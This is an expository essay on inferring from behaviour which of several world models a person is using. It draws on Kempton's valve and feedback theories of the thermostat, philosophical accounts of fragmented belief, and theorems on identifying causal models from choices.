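# Inferring Which World Model a Person Is Using from Their Behaviour

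## The problem: several world models behind one record of choices

People act on beliefs about how the world works, so an observer can try to infer those beliefs from their actions alone. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have built methods for this, and many of the standard methods assume that each person has a single set of beliefs that guides everything they do. But people often use one world model in some situations and an incompatible one in others. The observer then has to work out both what the models are and which one guided each action.

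Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, inferred from interviews with Michigan residents that people understand the household thermostat in two ways. On the *feedback theory*, the thermostat is an automatic switch that turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, and the furnace runs at a constant rate whenever it is on. On the *valve theory*, the dial works like a water tap, so a higher setting makes the furnace put out more heat per minute. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct. Predicting what a householder will do, however, requires knowing which theory the householder holds.

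The two theories often lead to the same behaviour. A feedback user picks a comfortable temperature and leaves the dial alone, because the thermostat will hold it. A valve user may also leave the dial alone after finding a middle setting where the heat coming in balances the heat leaking out. The theories predict different behaviour when someone walks into a cold house and wants it warm quickly. Only the valve user has a reason to turn the dial well past the temperature they want, because the feedback user believes this won't make the furnace run any faster. The predictions also differ when the weather turns colder, because only the valve user expects the house to cool down unless someone turns the dial up. Kempton suspected, without formal data, that most people hold some combination of the two theories, so the same person might use one theory on one day and the other on the next.

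### Definitions

A *world model* is a person's beliefs, true or false, about what causes what and what each action would lead to. The term is also used in artificial intelligence, where *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) applies it to an internal model of hidden states, how observations arise from them, and how actions change them. A householder's model has the same parts. The hidden state is what the furnace is doing, the observations include the room temperature and the warmth of the air at the vent, and the action is turning the dial. The feedback and valve theories differ mainly in their *transition belief*, the part of a world model that gives the probability of each next state after each action.

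The *context* of a choice is whatever in the person's situation affects which world model they use. A *regime* is a stretch of behaviour during which one world model stays active. The *gating rule* determines how the active model depends on context or the passage of time, and the observer usually cannot see it. For example, one householder might think of the thermostat as a valve when shivering and as a switch when looking at the heating bill. Another might drift from one theory to the other over a winter for no outward reason.

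The *reward function* separately represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each outcome. For the householder, it might count comfort and subtract the cost of fuel.

To get from beliefs and wants to actions, the observer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *softmax choice rule*: people choose better options, by their own lights, more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. If $k$ labels the active world model, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

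$$\pi_k(a \mid s; r) = \frac{\exp\{Q_k(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q_k(s,a')/\sigma\}}, \qquad Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p_k(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s').$$

Here $r$ is the reward function, $p_k$ is the transition belief of model $k$, $V_k(s')$ is the value the person expects to collect from state $s'$ onwards if model $k$ is right, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how noisy the choices look. When it is near zero, the person almost always takes the best option; as it grows, the options become closer to equally likely. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rule for a person who always takes the best option, judged partly on private, shifting considerations that the observer cannot see. If those considerations follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve,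 the choices the observer sees will have softmax probabilities. The formula also assumes that the person plans as if model $k$ were entirely correct and does not foresee switching to another model.

A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the data fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data of that kind would determine it. If both theories give every dial setting the same probability on a mild evening, we cannot learn which theory the householder holds from any number of mild evenings. We might learn it from a few evenings when the householder comes home to a cold house.

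### The likelihood

Suppose the observer has a record of $T$ choices, and for each choice $t$ knows the context $c_t$, the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The person holds $K$ world models, and the gating rule $g(k \mid c_t)$ gives the probability that model $k$ is active in context $c_t$. Since the observer does not see which model was active, they have to add up over the possibilities:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} g(k \mid c_t)\, \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t; r).$$

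Each factor is a weighted average. The probability of a high setting on a given evening is the probability that a valve user chooses one times the chance that the valve theory is active, plus the probability that a feedback user chooses one times the chance that the feedback theory is active.

This version treats every choice as a fresh draw of the active model. If models tend to stay active for a while, the gating rule must also depend on which model was active before, and the sum then runs over whole sequences of hidden labels $z_1,\dots,z_T$:

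$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \sum_{z_1,\dots,z_T} \prod_{t=1}^{T} g(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, c_t)\, \pi_{z_t}(a_t \mid s_t; r),$$

where the first label depends on the context alone. A statistician would call this a hidden Markov model, meaning a model in which an unseen state changes over time and determines the probabilities of what the observer sees. Researchers already fit close relatives of it to laboratory data. In *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) a hidden variable marks whether a subject is engaged or lapsed on each trial, and the chance of moving between the two depends on recorded covariates. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) uses a similar two-valued variable and lets engagement vary with such things as mood. Being engaged is a strategy rather than a world model, but the bookkeeping is the same.

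The place of the sum matters. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) also averages over $K$ types with different subjective beliefs, but there the average is taken once for each person, over the likelihood of that person's choices as a whole:

$$\prod_{i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \prod_{t} \pi_k(a_{it} \mid s_{it}),$$

with $\lambda_k$ the share of type $k$ in the population. That formula describes a street in which some households believe in valves and others in switches, each for good. It has no room for a household that does both.

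We have also deliberately left out the probability of each change of state, which is part of the full likelihood in Rawat and Rust. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Under that assumption, the furnace's actual behaviour would reveal what the householder believes about it. But a valve user's beliefs are wrong, so we can infer them only from the person's choices, not from recordings of the furnace.

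The observer therefore has to infer five things: the number of models $K$, the content of each model (above all its transition belief $p_k$), the gating rule $g$, the label $z_t$ of the currently active model, and the reward function $r$. Practical observers often care most about $z_t$. The reward function complicates the inference because different wants can produce the same behaviour as different beliefs. For example, a feedback user who likes a very hot room also sets the dial high.

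### One update on the thermostat

In the simplest case, the observer knows everything except the active model. The householder comes home to a cold house and can choose a high setting or an ordinary one. In this invented example, the valve user chooses the high setting with probability 0.7 and the feedback user with probability 0.1. Under the softmax rule, this means that the valve user values the high setting about $0.85\sigma$ more than the ordinary one, and the feedback user values it about $2.2\sigma$ less. The feedback user's probability should not be zero. Kempton points out that a person coming in from outside still feels cold when the air first reaches the right temperature, because their clothes and the walls have not yet warmed up, so overshooting can make sense even to someone who knows that the thermostat is a switch.

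The observer starts with even odds and sees one high setting. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{valve} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.35}{0.40} = 0.875.$$

The high setting is seven times as likely under the valve theory as under the other, so the odds move from 1:1 to 7:1. The result also depends on the starting odds. Kempton roughly estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans use at least part of the valve theory, and an observer who began with a probability of 0.25 would end at 0.70 after the same evidence.

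The 0.875 applies to that evening. It also applies to tomorrow if the householder never switches models, but if the gating rule picks a model afresh each day, the observer learns nothing new about tomorrow from it.

### Fragmented belief

Philosophers arrived at much the same structure while thinking about inconsistent beliefs. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), reported having once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person might behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. Each of these patterns of behaviour makes sense on an ordinary map. Egan thinks that crediting him with a single, impossible map containing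 all three beliefs gets his behaviour wrong, because he neither chooses directions at random nor takes up exotic geometry.

Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's idea that a person's beliefs are an atlas rather than one map. A list of the maps would not distinguish Lewis from someone who has the same two maps but uses each where Lewis uses the other. Egan therefore suggests representing a person by a set of pairs, each consisting of a body of belief and the type of context in which it guides behaviour. In terms of the likelihood, the bodies of belief are world models and the context types specify a gating rule.

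*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) sets out the pairs as an "access table". Its example is Jack, who can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H but cannot answer when asked who lives in 23-H. He has the information for one purpose and lacks it for another, so describing him simply as believing it, or as not believing it, gets one of his answers wrong. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) turns the table into a rule of choice, under which a person in a given condition should maximise expected utility using the probabilities in that condition's row. Elga and Rayo take the underlying idea from Robert Stalnaker, who argued in 1984 that each of a person's actions can follow from a coherent view of the world even if no single view guides them all. Adding softmax noise and a probabilistic gating rule to their rule gives the likelihood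 above.

The likelihood, as written, cannot represent someone who acts on one set of beliefs while speaking from another. Egan describes Ron, a strong chess player who gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice while playing his own game well. A householder could likewise turn the dial to maximum while explaining to a child that the thermostat is only a switch. The model would need a separate hidden label for each kind of behaviour to cover such people.

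### Do the fragments exist?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that fragments don't correspond to anything psychologically real. Part of the argument draws on memory research. Whether a memory comes to mind depends on cues specific to it. A picture of an octopus may bring back what a person knows about octopuses but not what they know about spiders, although the same memory system holds both. The boundaries of a "fragment" would then cut across the divisions that psychologists have found.

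Norby also argues that the theory explains nothing. Its central law would be that a person acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But "active" here means only that the fragment is guiding behaviour, so the law reduces to the claim that people act on a belief when they act on it. A defender could specify the conditions under which each belief comes into play, but Norby replies that behaviour could then be predicted from those conditions alone, without the fragments. Weakening the law to say that believers act on their beliefs in *some* circumstances doesn't help either. A listener who goes along with talk of "the man with the gold tooth" also acts in some circumstances as if the tooth were gold, while knowing that it is not.

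Elga and Rayo respond by making no claim about mental machinery. The rows of an access table need not match modules in the brain, just as a decision theorist can assign someone a degree of belief without saying how the brain stores it. They justify a row by the behaviour it predicts. To keep the table from being a mere list of reactions, they require its conditions to be fine enough to capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. Egan calls the choice of constraints an open and urgent question.

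This reply is good enough for an observer with a record of choices only if each model ties several choices together, a condition that Norby's argument brings out. An observer who allows as many models as choices can fit any record perfectly but predict nothing. The hypothesis that the valve theory is active therefore has content only if a high setting in a cold house also makes it more likely that the same person, in the same regime, will turn the dial up when the weather changes. Observers can test whether it does. If beliefs instead come to mind one at a time, each on its own cue, such predictions will fail and a list of cues will do better. In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) go further than Elga and Rayo and hold that fragments are real, separately accessible stores of information. They therefore predict that changing a feature of the context unrelated to the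 task can change a person's answer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is somewhere in between. He finds fragmentation models more promising than at least one rival but still "a crude simplification".

### Switching and its look-alikes

A householder who reads the manual and gives up the valve theory has changed their mind because of new evidence, and should not return to the old behaviour the next time they enter a cold house. Someone who switches between world models needs no new evidence, and switches back when the earlier context returns. To tell the two apart, Egan asks whether any plausible series of updates could lead from the earlier beliefs to the later ones. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a conditioning experiment that shows why a short record can mislead. A dog learns in one place that a bell means food, then unlearns it in a second place, where the bell rings and no food comes.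 An observer who stopped there would conclude that the association had gone, but the dog salivates at the bell again when it returns to the first place. The same effect occurs in people. Updating and switching can also mix, since on Egan's account new evidence may change some of a person's maps and leave others as they were.

Ignorance is also different from failing to access what one knows. Egan tells of a friend whose television went dark in a power cut and who went upstairs to check email on a desktop computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity, so a gap in their knowledge doesn't explain the trip. Schwarz makes the same point about overlooking an easy checkmate, which he calls a problem "of access, not ignorance". An observer can distinguish the two by looking at other contexts, where the person will use information they had merely failed to access. A person can also be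 wrong about the current state of things while having the right model of how they work, like a feedback user who doesn't know that a window is open. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula for that case. It infers a person's goal and their changing beliefs about the state from their actions, using a single rule for how states follow one another.

The last look-alike is a change in what the person wants. A householder may turn the dial high on the evening a guest arrives and keep it low for the rest of the month, while holding the feedback theory throughout. Elga and Rayo allow for this by letting each row of an access table hold a value function as well as probabilities, so that wants can vary with context as beliefs do. In the likelihood, $r$ would get its own hidden label. People use both beliefs and wants to explain one another's behaviour. *Learning the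 Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an experiment in which subjects had to explain an agent's actions without being told what it liked or knew. Explanations by false belief and by preference were both rated above explanations by inconsistency over time.

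## What choices reveal about a causal model

Observers often don't know the candidate models in advance, as they do with the valve and feedback theories, so they have to infer a model's content from the person's choices. Several theorems show when this is possible for *causal* models. A causal model adds the mechanism behind each result to a transition belief, so it also has implications for changes that nobody has made yet. The theorems differ mainly in what the observer can vary: the actions on offer, the data the person sees, the environment, or nothing.

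### Causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with one equation for each, which computes the variable from its causes and from chance. For a householder in winter, the variables might be the dial setting $D$, the reading $T$ on the thermostat's own thermometer, the heat $H$ coming from the furnace, and the room temperature an hour later. The two theories of the thermostat can share every equation except the one for heat:

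$$\text{feedback: } H = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } T < D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{valve: } H = cD,$$

where $h$ is the furnace's single rate and $c$ is a constant. A *causal graph* records only what depends on what, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. Both theories have an arrow from the dial to heat. Only the feedback theory has an arrow from the thermometer reading to heat.

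An *intervention*, written $do(T=25)$, replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Someone who puts a warm lamp beside the thermostat performs this intervention, and a high reading no longer goes with a warm room. A feedback user expects the furnace to cut out and the house to go cold, while a valve user expects no change. By seeing whether a person objects to the lamp in January, an observer can therefore learn whether their model has an arrow from the thermostat's reading to the furnace, which watching them on comfortable evenings would not reveal.

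### Preferences over interventions

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove how much of a causal model such preferences determine. The observer must know how the person ranks every *conditional intervention*, which is a plan built from basic actions that set one or more variables to chosen values. An example is "if the room is below 15 degrees, set the dial to 25, otherwise leave it". The conditions may also mention background variables that nobody can set, such as the weather. With three two-valued variables that people can set and one two-valued background variable, there are 27 basic actions (counting doing nothing) and 16 complete descriptions of the world, which makes about $8 \times 10^{22}$ different plans. Many of these plans include steps that a householder never gets to take, such as setting the furnace's output by hand.

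The ranking is informative because the observer can look for redundant steps. Let $a$ be the state in which the house is cold, the dial is at zero and the furnace is off, and compare two plans:

$$\textbf{if } a \textbf{ then } do[D \leftarrow 20,\ H \leftarrow h] \quad\sim\quad \textbf{if } a \textbf{ then } do[D \leftarrow 20].$$

The plan on the right turns the dial to 20, and the plan on the left also sets the furnace to its full rate. A feedback user is indifferent between them (written $\sim$) because turning the dial to 20 in a cold house already brings the furnace to its full rate. A valve user thinks 20 gives only moderate heat and so prefers the plan with the extra step. The observer can find which extra steps make no difference to the person, and so learn what the person thinks the first step would cause.

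Halpern and Piermont need five axioms. *Cancellation* applies when two lists of plans prescribe the same basic actions the same number of times in every possible state. If the plans are paired off, the person can't weakly prefer the first list's plan in every pair and strictly prefer it in at least one. This rules out circular preferences, among other things. *Model uniqueness* requires that for each setting of the background variables, at most one complete description of the world makes a difference to the ranking. The person may be unsure about the weather, but not about how the furnace works. *Definiteness* requires every other variable to take some value after an intervention. *Centeredness* requires that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, and *recursivity* rules out loops through which a variable affects itself.

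A ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when the person acts as if they were maximising expected utility using a structural causal model, a probability distribution over background conditions, and a utility for each complete outcome. An observer can therefore use the theorem as a test, because no single causal model of this kind can account for a complete ranking that breaks one of the axioms.

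Sometimes, however, more than one causal model fits a person's choices. A householder who cares only about warmth may not mind whether the furnace runs at its full rate for half an hour or at half rate for an hour. Adding either as an extra step then leaves the householder indifferent, so the observer can't tell which one the householder expected. Halpern and Piermont show that the ranking determines the causal model, for the background conditions that matter to the person, if and only if exactly one value passes the redundancy test each time. The method therefore reveals beliefs about a variable only where the person cares about its value.

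*Causality* (Schenone 2017) defines a person's causal model by how they would bet. The person picks a policy that forces some variables to chosen values, then places a monetary bet on the others. This framework stays closer to Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty. The person treats education as a cause of earnings if forcing education to a different level, while holding ability constant, changes how they would bet on earnings. Choices that satisfy the axioms yield a unique causal graph, but Schenone intends the axioms as rules for an analyst's statistical model and sets aside whether real people obey them.

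A householder might use the valve theory when shivering and the feedback theory when reading the heating bill. An observer who pools these occasions finds no single ranking, because the householder prefers 25 to 20 on one evening and 20 to 25 on another. Averaging doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that full heat is worth 1 to the householder, half heat 0.5 and no heat 0, and that each theory accounts for half of the record. Turning the dial to 20 is worth 0.5 under the valve theory (if 20 means half heat) and 1 under the feedback theory, so its average value is 0.75. Adding "and set the furnace to full" changes the value to 1, adding "and set it to half" changes it to 0.5, and adding "and turn it off" changes it to 0. This violates definiteness, because every possible extra step makes a difference. If the furnace also had a three-quarter rate worth 0.75, the averaged preferences would pass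 this test, and the observer would credit the householder with the belief that 20 means three-quarter heat, which isn't part of either theory.

Model uniqueness also fails, because if the dial is already at 20 in a cold house, one description of the world has the furnace at full and another has it at half, and both affect the averaged ranking. Ranking by the majority of choices is no better once there are three models. Suppose the person ranks low over medium over high on a third of occasions, medium over high over low on another third, and high over low over medium on the rest. Most choices then favour low over medium, medium over high, and high over low. This cycle violates Cancellation, even though the person is consistent on each occasion.

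### Changing the data a person sees

Few observers can offer people control over a burner. Ellis and Thysen (2022), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, vary the evidence instead. Their decision maker sees a dataset of past actions and outcomes, interprets it with a fixed causal graph $R$, and then chooses. To predict what follows from action $a$, the decision maker multiplies together how often each variable took its value given its direct causes in the graph:

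$$q_R(x \mid do(a)) = \prod_{j} q(x_j \mid x_{R(j)}).$$

Here $q$ is the frequencies in the dataset and $R(j)$ is the set of direct causes of variable $j$, with the action set to $a$ wherever it is among them. The graph determines which correlations the person treats as causal effects. The observer records how often the person takes each action after seeing each dataset. The method requires only that the person most often takes the action with the best predicted result, which is true under the softmax rule and many others.

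The running example is a doctor who treats Alzheimer's disease. Two features of the brain, amyloid plaques and neurofibrillary tangles, go with the disease, and the doctor has seen simulated records of 80 patients:

| Features present | Patients | Of whom healthy | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Plaque only | 10 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Tangles only | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 30 | 9 | 0.3 |

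Patients on treatment $a$ almost never have plaque, and patients on treatment $b$ almost always do. Tangles occur in 10 of the 40 patients without plaque and in 30 of the 40 with it. A doctor who regards tangles as a *consequence* of treatment expects them to become rarer under $a$, and so weights the rows by the tangle rate that goes with each treatment:

$$do(a):\ \tfrac34(0.6) + \tfrac14(0.2) = 0.5, \qquad do(b):\ \tfrac14(0.7) + \tfrac34(0.3) = 0.4.$$

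This doctor prescribes $a$. Another doctor regards tangles as a *confounder*, something already present that influenced which treatment past patients received. On that view, the new prescription can't change how common tangles are, so the doctor uses the overall rate of one half for both treatments:

$$do(a):\ \tfrac12(0.6) + \tfrac12(0.2) = 0.4, \qquad do(b):\ \tfrac12(0.7) + \tfrac12(0.3) = 0.5.$$

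This doctor prescribes $b$. Patients without plaque do better overall, but among patients with the same tangle status, those with plaque do better by 0.1. The relevant comparison depends on whether tangles come before or after the treatment. More data of this kind would not settle the disagreement, because both graphs fit any such dataset equally well. However, an observer can tell from the prescriptions which graph each doctor has.

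One dataset isn't enough to identify the whole graph. A doctor who thinks that treatment affects plaque, and that plaque affects health, also predicts 0.5 and 0.4 from this table. Ellis and Thysen study graphs in which any two direct causes of the same variable are themselves linked. They prove that two such graphs can account for the same choices across all datasets if and only if they share the outcome the person cares about, the confounders, and the shortest causal chains to the outcome from the action or from a confounder. A chain counts as shortest if the graph has no shortcut between its steps.

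Any other differences between graphs are invisible. Suppose one doctor thinks that treatment affects plaque and plaque affects health. A second agrees, but adds that part of plaque's effect on health comes about through tangles. The second doctor's extra detail averages out, because

$$\sum_{t} q(\text{health} \mid t, \text{plaque})\, q(t \mid \text{plaque}) = q(\text{health} \mid \text{plaque}),$$

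so the two doctors prescribe alike whatever data they see. Beliefs about what the outcome itself causes are invisible for a similar reason, since they have no bearing on the prediction.

The observer finds the causal chains from treatment to health in the doctor's graph by removing correlations from the data the doctor sees. If the doctor prescribes all treatments equally often whenever plaque is unrelated to everything else in the data, then every chain runs through plaque. If the doctor still prefers one treatment when tangles are the only thing correlated with treatment, and tangles lie on no chain, then the doctor must be adjusting for tangles as a confounder. A finite number of well-chosen datasets is enough to find the graph's identifiable parts.

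Ellis and Thysen call the doctor in this theory "dogmatic" about the graph, meaning that the doctor does not change it in response to the data. They defend this assumption with psychological work on how causal explanations become separated from the evidence behind them. Experiments with causal narratives also bear on this claim. Even people with a fixed graph can appear to switch models when their own choices generate the data. Ellis and Thysen describe a firm that thinks productivity depends only on education. If education is correlated with productivity among majority workers but not among minority workers, the firm will think education matters more when it hires more of the majority. An observer might think the firm had changed its model when only its data had changed.

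If a person really does switch between causal models, this method infers a graph that they never use. Suppose our doctor thinks only about plaque on the hospital ward and only about tangles in the outpatient clinic, and in each setting treats that marker as the only route from treatment to health. In the pooled prescriptions, the doctor becomes indifferent only when both markers' correlations with treatment and health are removed, not just one marker's. The method therefore infers a single graph in which treatment works through both markers at once.

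In an invented dataset that illustrates the mistake, half of the patients take drug A and half take drug B. On drug A, 40% have plaque and 60% have tangles. On drug B, the percentages are reversed, and the two markers are unrelated among patients on the same drug. A patient's chance of being healthy is 0.7, minus 0.1 if they have plaque and minus 0.3 if they have tangles. The doctor predicts a chance of 0.51 on A and 0.49 on B when thinking only about plaque, but 0.47 and 0.53 when thinking only about tangles. The graph with both routes gives 0.48 and 0.52. If 70% of prescriptions come from the ward, the doctor will usually choose drug A, but the recovered graph implies drug B. The observer will notice that this graph fails to predict the choices, but that failure alone won't show that two simpler graphs would predict them.

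### Near-optimal choices under many interventions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from how well an agent, human or artificial, copes when someone alters its environment. The agent knows what has changed and must do almost as well as possible without practice. A simple mechanism usually fails this test. For example, Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner. Whenever the room cools, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which cools the room further. A householder who understood the new wiring would turn the dial down.

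Levine uses a doctor's choice between two treatments to show why such adaptability reveals a model. A hidden variable with two values determines which treatment works. Someone sets the variable to 1 with probability $\alpha$, tells the doctor this probability, and observes which treatment the doctor prescribes as $\alpha$ varies. At the value of $\alpha$ where the doctor switches treatments, both must be worth the same to the doctor, so an observer who knows what the doctor wants can solve for what the doctor believes about the treatments' effects.

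The simplified proof in Richens and Everitt uses the same step to find causal links. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that treatment A cures a bacterial infection, treatment B cures a viral one, and any cure is worth 1. The observer wants to know the doctor's probability $p$ that the infection is bacterial if nobody has vaccinated the patient. The doctor hears of a group in which a share $q$ of patients are unvaccinated and otherwise untouched, while the rest certainly have the viral infection, and can't tell which patient is which. The advantage of treatment A is then

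$$q\,[\,p - (1-p)\,] - (1-q) = 2pq - 1,$$

which is zero at $q = 1/(2p)$. If the doctor changes from B to A as $q$ passes 0.625, then $p = 0.8$. If the same exercise with vaccinated patients gives a change at 0.833, the corresponding probability is 0.6. The difference means that the doctor thinks vaccination affects the type of infection, so the doctor's graph has a path from one to the other.

By repeating this step, Richens and Everitt prove that the best choices under all mixtures of *local interventions* identify the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, or hides some information from the agent. The theorem assumes that the best choice depends on how the environment behaves, and that the agent's decision doesn't alter the part of the environment that determines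 the utility. It holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects only the spread of an outcome but only the average matters, so changing the variable never changes the best choice. If an agent always comes within $\delta$ of the best expected utility, the worst error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links.

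The observer has to know the doctor's utility. Otherwise, a change at 0.625 would be equally consistent with a doctor who has $p = 0.6$ and values a bacterial cure five thirds as much as a viral one.

The model recovered in this way is a model of the real environment, since a badly wrong model would lead to large losses under some intervention. A valve user would do too badly for the theorem to apply in that form. But if a person chooses what is best by their own model under every intervention, the same change-point calculation recovers that model, even if the model is wrong.

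Later work removes some of the restrictions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to decisions that change the environment, as the householder's does when turning the dial heats the room. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of the environment. Suppose someone offers the householder a choice of two goals for the next hundred cold evenings with the dial at 20. The room must warm up within the hour either on at most $k$ evenings or on more than $k$, and the householder's first move has to show which goal they are attempting. As $k$ rises, a capable householder will switch from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" at about the expected number of successes, which gives the observer an estimate of the probability of success.

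For an agent that can pursue sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, and that succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, Richens and colleagues bound the error in each transition probability $P$ by

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $n = 101$, this comes to 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. They also prove that agents who aim only at the next state need not reveal anything about these probabilities. The proof assumes an agent that never randomises, which doesn't describe people who follow the softmax rule. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows random choice if $\delta$ is below one half. The observer then checks which first move has a probability above one half. The error still shrinks towards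 zero as the goals get longer.

None of these proofs is designed to detect several models in one agent. Suppose the doctor's probability of a bacterial infection in unvaccinated patients is 0.8 on half the days and 0.6 on the others. The algorithm of Richens and Everitt estimates the change point from the share of randomly drawn mixtures in which the agent picks a given option. Pooling the days would give a change point of about 0.73 and imply a probability of 0.69, which the doctor never holds. In the full record, however, the doctor never prescribes A when $q$ is below 0.625, prescribes it about half the time between 0.625 and 0.833, and always prescribes it above that. Two steps instead of one suggest two models, though noisy choices could make the steps hard to distinguish.

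A person who uses many models can also appear to use only one. A doctor might learn a separate set of rules for each ward, each of which works only there, and never combine them. This doctor's choices could still be near-optimal under every intervention. The observer would then recover the one true causal model, even though none of the doctor's models contains it. As Levine points out, the theorem does not establish how the agent represents the recovered model, or whether the agent represents it at all.

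### Predicting a choice in a new situation

Often the observer can't vary anything, but still wants to predict what someone will do when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how far an observer can do this using a record from one environment. The paper is about AI systems, but its assumptions could apply to people. It assumes that the agent has a structural causal model, maximises expected utility according to it, and is *grounded*, which means that its beliefs about the effects of every decision are correct in the familiar environment. The observer has a record of decisions, circumstances and outcomes from that environment, but doesn't know the agent's causal model. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better under every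 causal model that fits the record.

Suppose that the new situation forces a set of variables $Z$ to take the value $z$, and that the agent observes $C = c$. Let $P_d$ be the distribution of events in the familiar environment when the agent takes decision $d$, and let $Y$ be the utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if, for some other decision $d$,

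$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid c,z]\,P_d(c,z)}{P_d(c,z) + 1 - P_d(z)} \;-\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{P_{d^*}}[Y \mid c,z]\,P_{d^*}(c,z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)}{P_{d^*}(c,z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)} \;>\; 0.$$

This formula compares the worst case for $d$ with the best case for $d^*$. The record shows outcomes for cases where $Z$ already had the value $z$. For the other cases, a share $1 - P_d(z)$ under decision $d$, nobody has seen what happens when something forces $Z$ to be $z$. The formula therefore counts them all as failures for $d$ and successes for $d^*$. If $d$ still scores higher, the agent can't prefer $d^*$ under any model that fits the record.

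When there is no $C$ to observe and the outcome is simply good ($Y=1$) or bad ($Y=0$), the condition reduces to

$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}0) > 1.$$

This condition is hard to satisfy. If the decision doesn't affect $Z$, neither term can exceed the probability of $z$, so the observer can't rule anything out unless $z$ occurred in more than half of the familiar cases.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose outcome also depends on their blood pressure, $Z$. The patients fall into five equally common types, and only types 1 and 4 naturally have $Z = 1$. In the record, treatment 1 works for 60% of all patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Among those with $Z = 1$, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Now all the patients also take a second drug that fixes $Z$ at 1.

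Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice. Under one causal model that fits the record, it is: with the second drug, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. But under another model that fits the record equally well, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The models agree about patients of types 1 and 4 and disagree about the other three types, whom nobody has seen with $Z = 1$. The theorem gives the worst case for each treatment's advantage over the other:

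$$\text{treatment 1: } 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4, \qquad \text{treatment 0: } 0 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.8.$$

Neither number is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record still narrows the possibilities a little, because without it the worst case for each would be $-1$.

Switching between models weakens this theorem less than the others, because its condition already covers every model that fits the record. If all of a person's models are grounded, a decision that the observer has ruled out stays ruled out whichever model is active. But requiring every model to be grounded is a strong assumption. If a householder is grounded when using the feedback theory but not when using the valve theory, the setting that the observer has ruled out may be the best one according to the valve theory.

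### Applying the results one context at a time

An observer could try to avoid these problems by grouping the choices by context and recovering a separate model from each group. Elga and Rayo's access table would then have a causal model in every row. But the observer needs to know which features of the situation matter. If shivering is what leads the householder to use the valve theory, grouping the evenings by day of the week would leave a mixture of models in every group.

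Each pile must also contain all the variation that the theorem requires: a complete ranking of plans for Halpern and Piermont, a set of specially built datasets for Ellis and Thysen, and responses to every mixture of local interventions for Richens and Everitt. A householder may shiver for only ten minutes after coming home, so the observer has little time to collect this much data in that context. The observer's own questions can also change the context. Asking about the furnace's burner may bring the feedback theory to mind, and showing a doctor a table with a column for tangles may make the doctor think about tangles. The observer would then put choices based on one model in a pile meant for another.

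The observer could instead treat the context as another background variable in a single large model. Halpern and Piermont allow conditions on background variables, so one equation could have the furnace work as a valve when the householder is shivering and as a switch otherwise. This model might fit every choice the householder makes on the spot, but it would attribute to the householder the strange belief that the furnace works differently depending on how cold they feel.

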